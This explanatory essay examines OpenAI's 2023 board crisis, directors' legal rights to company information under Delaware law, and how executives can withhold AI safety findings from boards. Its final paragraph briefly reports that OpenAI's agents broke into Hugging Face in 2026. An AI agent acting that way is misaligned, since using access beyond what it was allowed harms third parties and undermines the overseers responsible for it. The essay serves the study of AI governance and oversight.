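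Shortly before midnight, Altman suggested to Murati that the staff "get a petition of everyone saying they will quit". Earlier in the evening, they had discussed sending a letter. At 1:16 on Monday morning, Murati checked with Nadella that Microsoft would offer every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay in a new subsidiary, which Altman and Brockman would lead. She was taking the promise out of the public version and would tell staff privately. Nadella confirmed the offer at 7:10.

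Murati was the first to sign the letter. Of about 770 employees, 745 signed, threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman and about the decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. On Tuesday evening Murati told Scott that there was an agreement. Altman would return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, but without a seat on the board. Of the three outside directors who had read Sutskever's memo, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

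### Why nearly everybody signed

Toner attributed employees' support for Altman partly to money and partly to fear. Employees were about to have a chance to sell shares in a tender offer that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. She said other employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him when he might return. She also accepted that many people loved their teams, cared about the work and did not want the company to fall apart. They had been told, wrongly in her view, that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately.

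Employees may also simply have been loyal to Altman. Many had worked with him for years and had no personal reason to think him dishonest, and the directors had given them no evidence that he was.

Nobody can tell from the signatures alone how many people had each reason for signing. Colleagues could see who had signed, so the last few hundred people were under more pressure than the first few. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave fairly low-risk, because anyone who carried it out would have had a job at the same pay. An employee who disliked Altman but wanted to keep their team together and hoped to sell shares still had good reason to sign.

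Sutskever is the clearest case of someone who signed without trusting Altman. Weeks earlier, he had sent the directors a memo arguing for Altman's dismissal. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a large financial interest in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to Reuters, but he said he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. He had wrongly expected the staff not "to feel strongly either way".

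### Murati's defence

Murati has defended both her complaints and her support for Altman's return. She said in her deposition that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman to stay. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* quotes her as saying that the directors' handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos". In June 2026 she told an interviewer that the company would have "imploded" without her, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. She also said she should have pushed harder for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency.

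Much of this is consistent, because a manager can complain about her chief executive, even to the board, without wanting the board to dismiss him on a Friday with no preparation. Her 2022 document also supports her account, because it suggests many ways Altman could improve.

Sutskever's testimony is harder to fit with it. He said he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". If so, she at least knew that removal was a possibility when she supplied the screenshots. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but didn't definitely remember doing so. Toner recalled the executives saying that Altman was not the right person to lead the company, but didn't specify which of the two said it. It may have been Sutskever, with Murati agreeing less firmly than the directors believed. The directors seem to have taken her complaints as a promise of support, and it isn't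 clear that they asked her directly what she would do if they acted on them.

### The WilmerHale review

The agreement on Altman's return included an investigation. In December 2023 Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The lawyers were to review the events that led to the dismissal. This was narrower than an inquiry into Altman's conduct as chief executive, although they could hardly ignore that conduct. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, relays a claim that the lawyers were not offering witnesses confidentiality. The claim is hearsay, but employees reportedly had the same worry.

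OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between the directors and Altman. OpenAI said in its summary that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, and "without a full inquiry" or a chance for Altman to respond. It also said that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated some of the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

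The criticism of the process is persuasive, since it agrees with Sutskever's own account. The finding about Altman's conduct is much weaker than it sounds, because "did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. They could still have been entitled, and even right, to do so. The summary also does not explain why trust broke down. The loss of trust was Altman's fault if he repeatedly misled the directors, but largely theirs if they misread honest mistakes or relied too heavily on two unhappy executives. OpenAI published nothing that would help a reader decide which happened.

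OpenAI did not publish a written report of the review. Toner and McCauley pointed out in *The Economist* in May 2024 that employees, the press and the public had not been able to read the findings. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and that commissioning the review had been their first step.

Accounts differ on what later directors learned. *The New Yorker* reported that Altman recalled new board members receiving oral briefings about the investigation, but that a person involved in the investigation contradicted him. Any oral briefing would have left the directors without a written account to reread or compare with the documents. Without a briefing, some of the directors now overseeing Altman may know little more about his dismissal than the public does.

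### Evidence that others could not check

The dismissal remained legally valid even after Sutskever changed sides. Three of the four remaining directors were outsiders, and they could have kept Shear as chief executive and refused to resign. But almost all of the staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, so the directors might have ended up controlling a company with hardly any employees.

The dismissal could last only if Microsoft, the senior executives and much of the staff accepted it. They had to take the directors' word that Altman could not be trusted, and Altman could dispute it. The directors had been in a similar position when Altman told them which safety reviews a model had passed. Some of the evidence was easy to check, since Microsoft helped run the DSB and could have looked up whether it had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. But the directors would have had to tell Microsoft why they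 wanted to know.

Showing people the screenshots might not have saved the decision. Murati had supplied many of them and Sutskever had written the memo, and both still signed the staff letter. For Sutskever, at least, the danger to the company mattered more than what he knew about Altman. The directors also needed a successor whom the staff would follow, and they named Murati without making sure that she would defend the decision.

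The directors could have suspended Altman while outside lawyers interviewed the people named in the memo. The lawyers could have confirmed or rejected the claims without publishing the screenshots, and the directors would have had findings to show Microsoft and the senior executives. A suspension would also have given Altman weeks to campaign for his job, and the inquiry might have found the evidence weaker than it looked. But he began campaigning within hours of the dismissal anyway, and the review by outside lawyers started only after he had won his job back.

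## What directors are legally entitled to know

OpenAI's outside directors relied on Altman for information, but they also had legal rights to get it without him. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. Altman ran OpenAI under the directors' authority, and they did not need his permission to investigate the company.

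Most of Delaware's corporate law is about businesses with shareholders, but one section adapts it to corporations without shares. A nonprofit's directors have the same right to inspect records as the directors of any other corporation. They also have the same protection when they rely on officers, unless the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise.

### The right to inspect records

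Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives any director the right to examine the corporation's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. A director can do this without the support of the rest of the board. If the company refuses, the director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection, and the company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

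Under Delaware law, directors have a much broader right to company records than shareholders do. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes a director's access as "virtually unfettered". The current Delaware Code requires shareholders to make a written demand under oath and describe the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and they usually get only formal documents such as minutes and board papers. None of these limits applies to directors. Delaware tightened the rules for shareholders in 2025, but directors already had their broader right when Altman was reporting to OpenAI's board.

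A director's right to inspect records under section 220(d) would presumably have covered test results for GPT-4, the red team's messages and OpenAI's copies of Deployment Safety Board decisions. But a model is arguably not a record, so a director might not have been able to use that right to get an account and try GPT-4. Section 220(d) also doesn't mention subsidiaries, which could have mattered because the outside directors sat on the nonprofit's board, while the company it controlled employed the staff and owned the models. This would have been a weak reason to refuse a request, because the nonprofit's control was so complete, but it could have caused delay.

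Microsoft also held some of the relevant records. According to the law firm Morris James's summary of a 2013 case, *Florida R&D Fund Investors v. Florida BOCA*, an agent outside Delaware had no statutory duty to produce the records it held. OpenAI's directors therefore probably could not have used section 220(d) to get the DSB files that only Microsoft had.

The right also ends when a director leaves the board, as Morris James notes in discussing *King v. DAG SPE* (2012). Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd lost it during 2023, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost it after Altman's return. Toner can no longer use it to get the minutes that might settle her disagreement with Altman. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board and kept the right.

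### When a company can refuse

The Court of Chancery explained how far a director's right to information extends in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), a dispute at Morgans Hotel Group. Jason Taubman Kalisman was a director of Morgans and a founding member of its largest shareholder, which had announced it would nominate its own board candidates. According to Kalisman, the other directors then began working on a major transaction without telling him. When he asked for information, the company's lawyer told him no transaction was under consideration.

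A few days later, on a Friday, Kalisman received notice of a board meeting the next day to approve the deal, which involved giving up one of the company's best-known hotels. More than 450 pages of documents arrived the same day. He objected to the short notice, but all the other directors who voted approved the deal.

Kalisman sued. Morgans argued that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, let it withhold documents from him. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster mostly disagreed. He wrote that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that a company can't choose which directors receive it. Because the company's lawyers advise all the directors jointly, the company can't claim the privilege against one of them.

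Laster recognised three exceptions. The directors may have agreed to a limit in advance. The board may appoint a committee with the excluded director's knowledge, and the committee can keep its own lawyers' advice private. The company may also withhold privileged material once it and the director are so clearly in conflict that he can no longer reasonably think the board's lawyers are acting for him. Morgans could use this last exception only from the day of the vote, because until then the other directors had hidden what they were doing.

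Morgans also argued that Kalisman would misuse the information. Laster replied that this fear was no reason to refuse, since the company could sue Kalisman if he did, although concrete evidence might have changed the result. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that simply didn't trust a director with a secret model. The court applied the rule on privileged information again in *Hyde Park v. FairXchange* in March 2023, according to McCarter & English's *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients*.

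Under this rule, OpenAI could hardly have used privilege to withhold its general counsel Jason Kwon's advice about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review from the outside directors, and a director could have asked Kwon directly.

But Altman and Greg Brockman were directors too, so the same rule protected them. In autumn 2023 the other four directors discussed the dismissal in secret, with legal advice. They are not known to have openly appointed a committee, and they were trying to hide the conflict from Altman. So if he had found out and demanded the lawyers' advice, OpenAI might have struggled to refuse him, depending partly on whether the lawyers represented the nonprofit or only the four directors. The four had good practical reasons for secrecy, but their legal case for it was weaker than their case for requesting information would have been.

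### Relying on what officers report

Delaware law doesn't require directors to check everything themselves. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records or on information from its officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the corporation chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their expertise. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a note in an online law casebook, adds that the reliance must be reasonable.

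Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. A director who believed this inaccurate report and voted accordingly would probably have been safe from a lawsuit over it. That protection may make a part-time director less likely to check whether a report is accurate.

However, a director who thinks the chief executive is lying can hardly rely on him in good faith. According to Khaleej Times, Mira Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Once the outside directors had heard complaints like this from senior executives, continuing to accept his reports unchecked would have been legally risky. They could have checked his reports independently or replaced him, and they chose to replace him.

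Section 141(e) may have protected the decision to dismiss Altman as well, because the directors relied on information from two executives and on their lawyers. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* on trial testimony that the board had followed bad legal advice, though experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Directors who follow bad advice in good faith are still protected if they chose their lawyers with reasonable care.

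### The duty of oversight

Directors may choose whether to inspect records, but they all have a duty of oversight. The idea comes from a 1996 Court of Chancery ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the illegal payments.

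Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them. He thought that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. The two sides had already agreed to a settlement in which Caremark would improve its supervision and the directors would pay nothing. Allen approved it because he considered the claims against the directors very weak. Caremark had internal policies and audits meant to catch illegal payments, and there was little evidence that the directors knew the law was being broken.

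Under later rulings, directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, and most of these cases fail before trial.

The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against directors proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2015 that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

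The lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors because, in its view, the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's monitoring worked, when he needed to show that there was none. The Supreme Court looked at what had reached the board. According to JD Supra, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report to them on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* adds that their minutes didn't discuss repeated positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell had nominally complied with the food regulator's monitoring rules, but this did not show that the directors were monitoring food safety.

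Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling that a court can infer bad faith if a board made no effort to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". The court was deciding only whether a shareholder's lawsuit could continue, so it assumed that the shareholder's factual claims were true.

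In 2021 the Court of Chancery reached a similar decision about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss safety regularly. It heard about safety mostly when management chose to raise it, and had no established way of receiving employees' safety complaints. The shareholders also alleged that after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash mainly as a publicity problem. The court therefore allowed the claim to proceed on both parts of the duty. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

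In January 2023, in a case about a former head of human resources at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. An officer who learns of a serious problem may have to report it upwards. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company and reports to the directors, so he may have to tell them about a serious problem in any part of it.

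### OpenAI's directors and the duty

Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI's directors for failing to oversee safety. The lack of a proper reporting system would have been the strongest part of such a claim. The DSB was a process inside the business, like Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations, and it isn't known to have reported to the directors. The board isn't known to have had a safety committee before 2024. McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, which is much like the situation at Boeing.

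According to Daily Journal, Toner testified that directors were routinely left uninformed. This testimony can also count against the directors, because they had a duty to set up a way of learning about major developments and, if they were used to not being informed, already knew that the existing arrangement didn't work.

In the directors' favour, the board clearly heard about safety. A briefing on GPT-4 frightened Hurd, and Altman told the board about the DSB's approvals, even if inaccurately. Toner said the directors had spent some time trying to create better processes. The duty requires only a good-faith attempt, so an unsuccessful one would probably have been enough.

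A claim would also have been difficult because the leading cases concern companies that broke the law or sold products that killed people. In 2022 and 2023 no US law required a safety review before a company released a language model, and little harm was known to have come from the disputed reviews. Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks. But OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that powerful AI benefits people, so model safety was at least as central to it as food safety was to Blue Bell. A court could reasonably have found model safety critical even without a law on it.

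It is harder to argue that the directors knowingly ignored warnings. *Mother Of Musk's Kids Defends Role As OpenAI Liaison* (Atkins, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that she had twice raised concerns about Altman's leadership. Nathan Labenz's warning about GPT-4 and the employee's news of the test in India had also reached outside directors. Checking Labenz's warning with the staff he had criticised was a poor way to investigate, but it wasn't a decision to do nothing. In autumn 2023 the directors dismissed Altman within weeks of hearing his executives' complaints, and OpenAI later criticised them for acting too fast.

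The case against an executive might have been stronger. If Altman knowingly kept the unapproved test in India from the board, which nobody has proved, he withheld the kind of warning that the McDonald's ruling covers.

### Who can enforce a nonprofit's duties

Shareholders usually bring oversight claims on a company's behalf, but OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders. Investors owned stakes in its subsidiary, not in the nonprofit itself. A sitting director can go to court to enforce the right to inspect records. Donors generally can't enforce a charity's duties, although Musk, a former donor, got his case to trial.

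State attorneys general are the main enforcers. Delaware's can act because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's because it operates and holds assets there. Both can investigate a charity and go to court to protect its purpose. In 2025 they used these powers to set terms for OpenAI's restructuring. There is no public sign that either had looked into what the directors knew about models in 2022 or 2023. An attorney general has even less access to information about the company's unreleased models than an outside director does, and usually starts an inquiry only after a complaint or a news report.

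### David Schizer's evidence

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified to the jury in the Musk trial about the nonprofit's governance. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, but had never been an expert witness. He spoke about customary practice among nonprofits, which can be more demanding than the law.

Schizer explained that directors owe a nonprofit duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. One of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. As with GPT-4 Turbo, Schizer took his facts from Musk's lawyer. On those facts, he said, Altman's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable.

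This fits the legal position fairly well. Directors may rely on their officers only in good faith, so they should not keep an officer who they believe is misleading them. Schizer's opinion shows that the directors were entitled to treat the matter as serious, but it does not show that Altman misled them. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had departed from normal practice.

OpenAI called three experts to answer Schizer, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the three professors OpenAI had named before the trial: Daniel Hemel, Peter Frumkin and John Coates. Musk's lawyers objected that their evidence would be repetitive. Hemel and Frumkin were to discuss how nonprofits work with profit-making businesses. Only Coates, a Harvard law professor, had governance among his proposed topics, and he was to testify only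 if the defence needed a rebuttal.

Hemel testified that it is "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have profit-making affiliates, citing the Mozilla Foundation, whose affiliate makes the Firefox browser, according to AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*, which relays a report by The Verge. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI on the case, says he assessed the restructuring and the partnership with Microsoft against the practices of large American charities.

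Hemel's evidence was a sensible answer to Schizer's criticism of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft, but it did not address whether a chief executive may give his board unreliable information about safety. The defence may have seen little to gain from arguing that he may, since few experts would agree. OpenAI's better argument was that Altman had not misled anyone.

### Knowing what to ask for

None of the former directors has publicly described making a formal demand for records under section 220(d), but they may still have seen some. Directors normally just ask for records, and Toner somehow found out what the DSB had actually approved. A formal demand would also have shown Altman that a director distrusted him, and a lawsuit to enforce it could have made the dispute public.

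The outside directors could have seen almost any record they knew about, so the law was not the main obstacle. Kalisman was also entitled to information about the transaction, but when he asked for it, the company's lawyer told him there was no transaction. Laster ruled on his request for privileged documents only two days after he filed it, but by then the board had approved the deal.

A director who doesn't know that a particular record exists can still ask for a whole category of records, since section 220(d) doesn't require a precise description. An outside director who had never heard of the test in India could have asked for every DSB decision and all correspondence about deploying GPT-4. The correspondence might well have mentioned India, but a part-time director would have had to recognise the significance of one message among thousands.

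The right also covers only existing records. A director could not have used it to make Altman answer questions or write a monthly list of unreleased models and planned launches. The outside directors needed a majority of the board to order him to do that, and they had one until Hurd left in July 2023, more than seven months after they learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. No record has become public of them ordering Altman to report every launch and safety review to them.

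## Confidentiality and the meaning of silence

OpenAI's outside directors had a legal right to see almost any record they asked for, but a chief executive can have defensible reasons for volunteering little about an unreleased model. Neither Altman nor the new board is known to have given these reasons in reply to the former directors. The reasons still need an answer, because executives at any AI company could give them when a board asks to hear more.

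### Reasons for telling directors less

The most serious reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model, and a competitor who learned how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 could have saved a great deal of work. Each additional person with such information is someone else a thief can hack or bribe. Outside directors may be easier targets than employees, since they have other jobs and may read board papers on their own laptops.

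To judge whether a model is safe, directors need the test results, the known failures and the plans for using it, but not the weights or the training method. Most of what they need is worth much less to a thief than the weights or the method. The cheapest way to protect the sensitive parts, such as a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards, is a secure reading room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in other fields. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on its secured computers, with a log of every visit, and take no copies away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems.

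A director could read a red team's results in the same way, but would have to go to the office. Executives who saw the log would know which files had worried the director, so the board's own lawyer should keep it.

The risk of leaks is also a weak argument for keeping GPT-4 from directors. OpenAI had already let selected customers and about 30 red teamers use it, so giving six outside directors access would have added little risk. One tester, Nathan Labenz, knew the model far better than the director he warned about it.

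Some directors also have ties to rivals or investors. If Adam D'Angelo had known about ChatGPT in advance, he could hardly have forgotten it when planning Poe, his own chat platform, however honest he was. The simplest remedy is recusal, in which a director stays out of any matter where he has a conflict of interest. Altman and Brockman did not vote on the Helion deal, but abstaining would not be enough here, because the problem is what the director learns. He would also have to leave the discussion and not receive the papers on that matter, though he would still receive information on everything else.

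Under the *Kalisman* ruling, a chief executive can't decide alone which directors to leave out, so the board would have to agree on the rule beforehand. Recusal is also difficult on a small board. By autumn 2023 OpenAI had three outside directors, and without D'Angelo only two would have been left to discuss a chat product. Filling the empty seats with people who had no such ties would have helped. The company could also ask departing directors to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and Williams note that with strong enough restrictions of this kind, outside evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

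A company may also have a need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their work requires. Applied fairly, the rule supports telling OpenAI's directors a lot, since their job was to decide whether its models served the mission. But not all nine directors needed to read what GPT-4 could explain about chemical weapons. A committee of two or three directors, vetted for the purpose, could read the sensitive evidence and give the others its conclusions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes something similar for staff, whose access to the most advanced internal systems would depend on need and possibly on security clearance.

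With a committee, the remaining directors would still get their information secondhand, but at least from fellow directors rather than from the executives they oversee. The board would have to choose the members itself, because a chief executive who decided who got clearance would be choosing his own overseers.

The wish for candour is harder to deal with. Researchers who think a director may read their messages might stop writing things like "this scares me". Charnock and colleagues warn that when outside evaluators are present, staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. That would also leave a worse record for the company's own safety reviewers. But they also note that staff may tell evaluators about worries they have never raised with management. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger with directors, who, unlike evaluators, can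 dismiss the chief executive.

The least disruptive option is to leave the researchers' working discussions alone and send directors the finished results, along with any tester's disagreement. The committee could read the raw messages when it had a specific question. However, the staff who write the summary could still omit a disagreement like the one they had with Labenz.

Finally, lawyers may advise executives to put little in writing, because courts can make companies hand over documents. Altman's email to the board about an open-source model, for example, became an exhibit in the Musk trial. This is a good reason to write carefully, but not to keep information from directors, who can read an existing test report without anyone creating a new document.

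### The breach of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

According to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, which summarises the newspaper's report, OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) reported that the company didn't alert the FBI either.

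OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to Carrier Management (2024). But in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, it said it had told the board about a security incident before he joined the company. If it meant this breach, its reply supports the two sources. Fortune reported that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board, which would mean he and OpenAI disagree about when it happened.

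OpenAI's executives evidently thought that directors could know about the hack when the public, and even the police, did not. The news stayed out of the press for about 15 months, although the whole staff knew and the board broke apart during that time. The hacker stole material from an employee forum rather than from papers prepared for directors.

The breach is a limited precedent. Executives had told all the staff about it, so they could hardly have kept it from the board, and telling directors about a break-in is different from telling them what the stolen discussions said about new models. But the breach does show that a company need not keep from its directors everything it keeps from the public.

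### When directors can learn from silence

Directors may be able to work out what a chief executive is withholding even if he says nothing. Economists have studied such inferences mostly in dealings between sellers and buyers, or between managers and investors.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He may say nothing, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to what he said.

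If the seller says there are at least six apples in the box, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He can't gain by hiding the number, so he states it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal some but not falsify any. If the buyer can detect that data are missing, and communication costs nothing, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to report everything.

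Suppose OpenAI's directors know that a safety review of a model has finished and that Altman has the result. If he leaves the result out of his report, they should assume it was bad, so he gains nothing by omitting it. They can infer this without knowing what the review found, but they do need to know that it took place.

Even then, some silences have innocent explanations. Grossman pointed out that a doctor could hardly explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient four years of medical school. Much of what researchers know about a new model is similarly hard to explain to a part-time director, and an executive may leave it out because explaining it would take too long.

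### When silence can hide a fact

The argument fails if directors aren't sure there is anything to tell. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that one reason managers might withhold information, even when releasing it would not damage the business, is that investors don't know whether they have any. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023) explain his model in *With a Grain of Salt*. A manager without news can't prove that he has none, so he stays silent. A manager with bad news can also stay silent, because investors can't tell the two apart.

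Suppose a chief executive may have received an unreleased model's safety score, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The directors think there is a 75 per cent chance that he has it. He wants them to think as highly of the model as possible, and he can withhold the score but not change it.

In this case he will report any score above about 33 and withhold the rest. When the directors hear nothing, he may have no score, which has a probability of 0.25, and their best guess is then 50. Or he may be hiding a score below 33, which has a probability of 0.75 × 1/3, also 0.25, and such scores average about 17. The two are equally likely, so the directors' estimate is halfway between 50 and 17, or about 33. He therefore does better by reporting a score of 40 but withholding a score of 20.

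If the directors were 96 per cent sure that he had the score, he could hide only scores below about 17. If they were certain, he could hide nothing, as with the apples. The directors can therefore reduce what he can hide by finding out which tests have taken place. A dated list of tests would be enough, even without the results.

### A worked example

Directors more often need to know how much to worry when they hear nothing. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that management has a serious finding about an unreleased model, such as a test in which the safeguards failed, and that it reports half of such findings.

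Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a serious finding, and management tells the directors about 15 of them and withholds the other 15. The directors then hear nothing about 85 models, 15 of which have a hidden finding. The chance that one of these 85 models has a serious finding is 15/85, or about 0.18, compared with 0.30 for all 100 models. Hearing nothing about a model should therefore make the directors only a little less worried about it.

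Now suppose the directors also have an independent channel, such as staff who can contact them directly, and learn of 60 per cent of findings through it whether or not management reports them. They learn of nine of the 15 hidden findings. They now hear nothing about 76 models, six of which have hidden findings, so the chance that a model they hear nothing about has a hidden finding falls to 6/76, or about 0.08.

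The next table adds two variations.

| Share of findings management reports | Independent channel | Hidden findings per 100 models | Models directors hear nothing about | Chance of a hidden finding after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | None | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| Half | Catches 60% | 6 | 76 | 8% |
| Nine in ten | None | 3 | 73 | 4% |
| None | Catches 60% | 12 | 82 | 15% |

These numbers are made up, and nobody appears to have measured how often AI executives report serious findings to their boards. But the example shows why the chief executive's honesty matters so much. Directors who have no independent channel but whose chief executive reports nine findings in ten are better off than directors who have a fairly good channel but whose chief executive reports half. Directors can't observe how often he reports, and if they believe he reports nine in ten when he really reports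 half, they will put the risk at 4 per cent when it is 18. Each time they discover something he did not mention, they should lower their estimate of how often he reports and treat all his other silences as weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

The last row shows how management might respond to the channel. Using a version of Dye's model, Schaefer (2022) found that more frequent leaks make it harder for managers to hide information but also give them a stronger incentive to try, because investors who see no leak are more inclined to think there was nothing to leak. Libgober and colleagues similarly found that managers are less likely to disclose early if they expect outside news to arrive later. In the example, if management stopped reporting anything once the channel existed, the risk after silence would be 15 per cent, and most of the channel's benefit would disappear. The directors should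 therefore keep demanding reports from management and compare them with what the channel delivers.

The example also assumes that the channel catches hidden findings as often as reported ones. It would probably catch them less often, because an executive who wants to hide a finding will tell fewer people about it. If the channel caught only findings that management was going to report anyway, the risk after silence would still be 18 per cent.

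An internal audit team would depend less on somebody deciding to speak up. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. It could look for problems and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that it would slow the company down, that senior management could capture it, and that its quality would depend on the people in it. A company could employ the auditors or hire them from outside. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this partly as a choice between information security and the auditors' independence.

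Directors cannot learn of a danger through any reporting channel if nobody has looked for it. Executives may prefer not to run a test if they expect that a serious finding would have to go to the directors.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

In a 2007 model by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, the chief executive decides how much to tell the board. Directors who know more can give him better advice, but they can also interfere more effectively. The stricter he expects them to be, the less he tells them. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board.

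Altman would have had a strong incentive to tell OpenAI's board little. Its part-time outside directors probably couldn't give him much advice about building AI models, though some had experience running technology businesses. Until July 2023 they could also have removed him without any insider's vote. Toner's testimony that he was not motivated to help the board oversee him is consistent with the model, but it is her opinion of his motives. His October 2022 email is evidence in the other direction, since he told the same directors about a plan they might have opposed.

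A friendlier board would have been a poor solution for OpenAI, because its directors were there to put the mission ahead of profit. A board that never objected might have been kept fully informed without influencing any decisions. An independent channel for information is a better solution, because directors can then be strict and still learn some of what they need to know.

### Models that are never launched

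The outside directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, too late to influence the decision to release it, though they could still object afterward. An executive who conceals a model that the company plans to release knows that the directors will find out when it launches and may ask why he didn't tell them.

A company may never launch a model that it uses only for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the ways outsiders learn about public systems, including users' reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage, and write that internal deployment "generates no such signals". They were writing about regulators and the public, but an outside director whose only source besides the company is the news is in much the same position. Even Microsoft's test in India left a trace in users' complaints, which would not have existed if Microsoft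 had given the model only to its own engineers.

Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their best systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. A company that uses a model to speed up its own research may gain more by keeping the model to itself than by selling access. If Stix and colleagues are right, an executive could say nothing about an important model for as long as the company uses it. An accident can still expose internal use, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but directors should not have to rely on accidents to learn about it.

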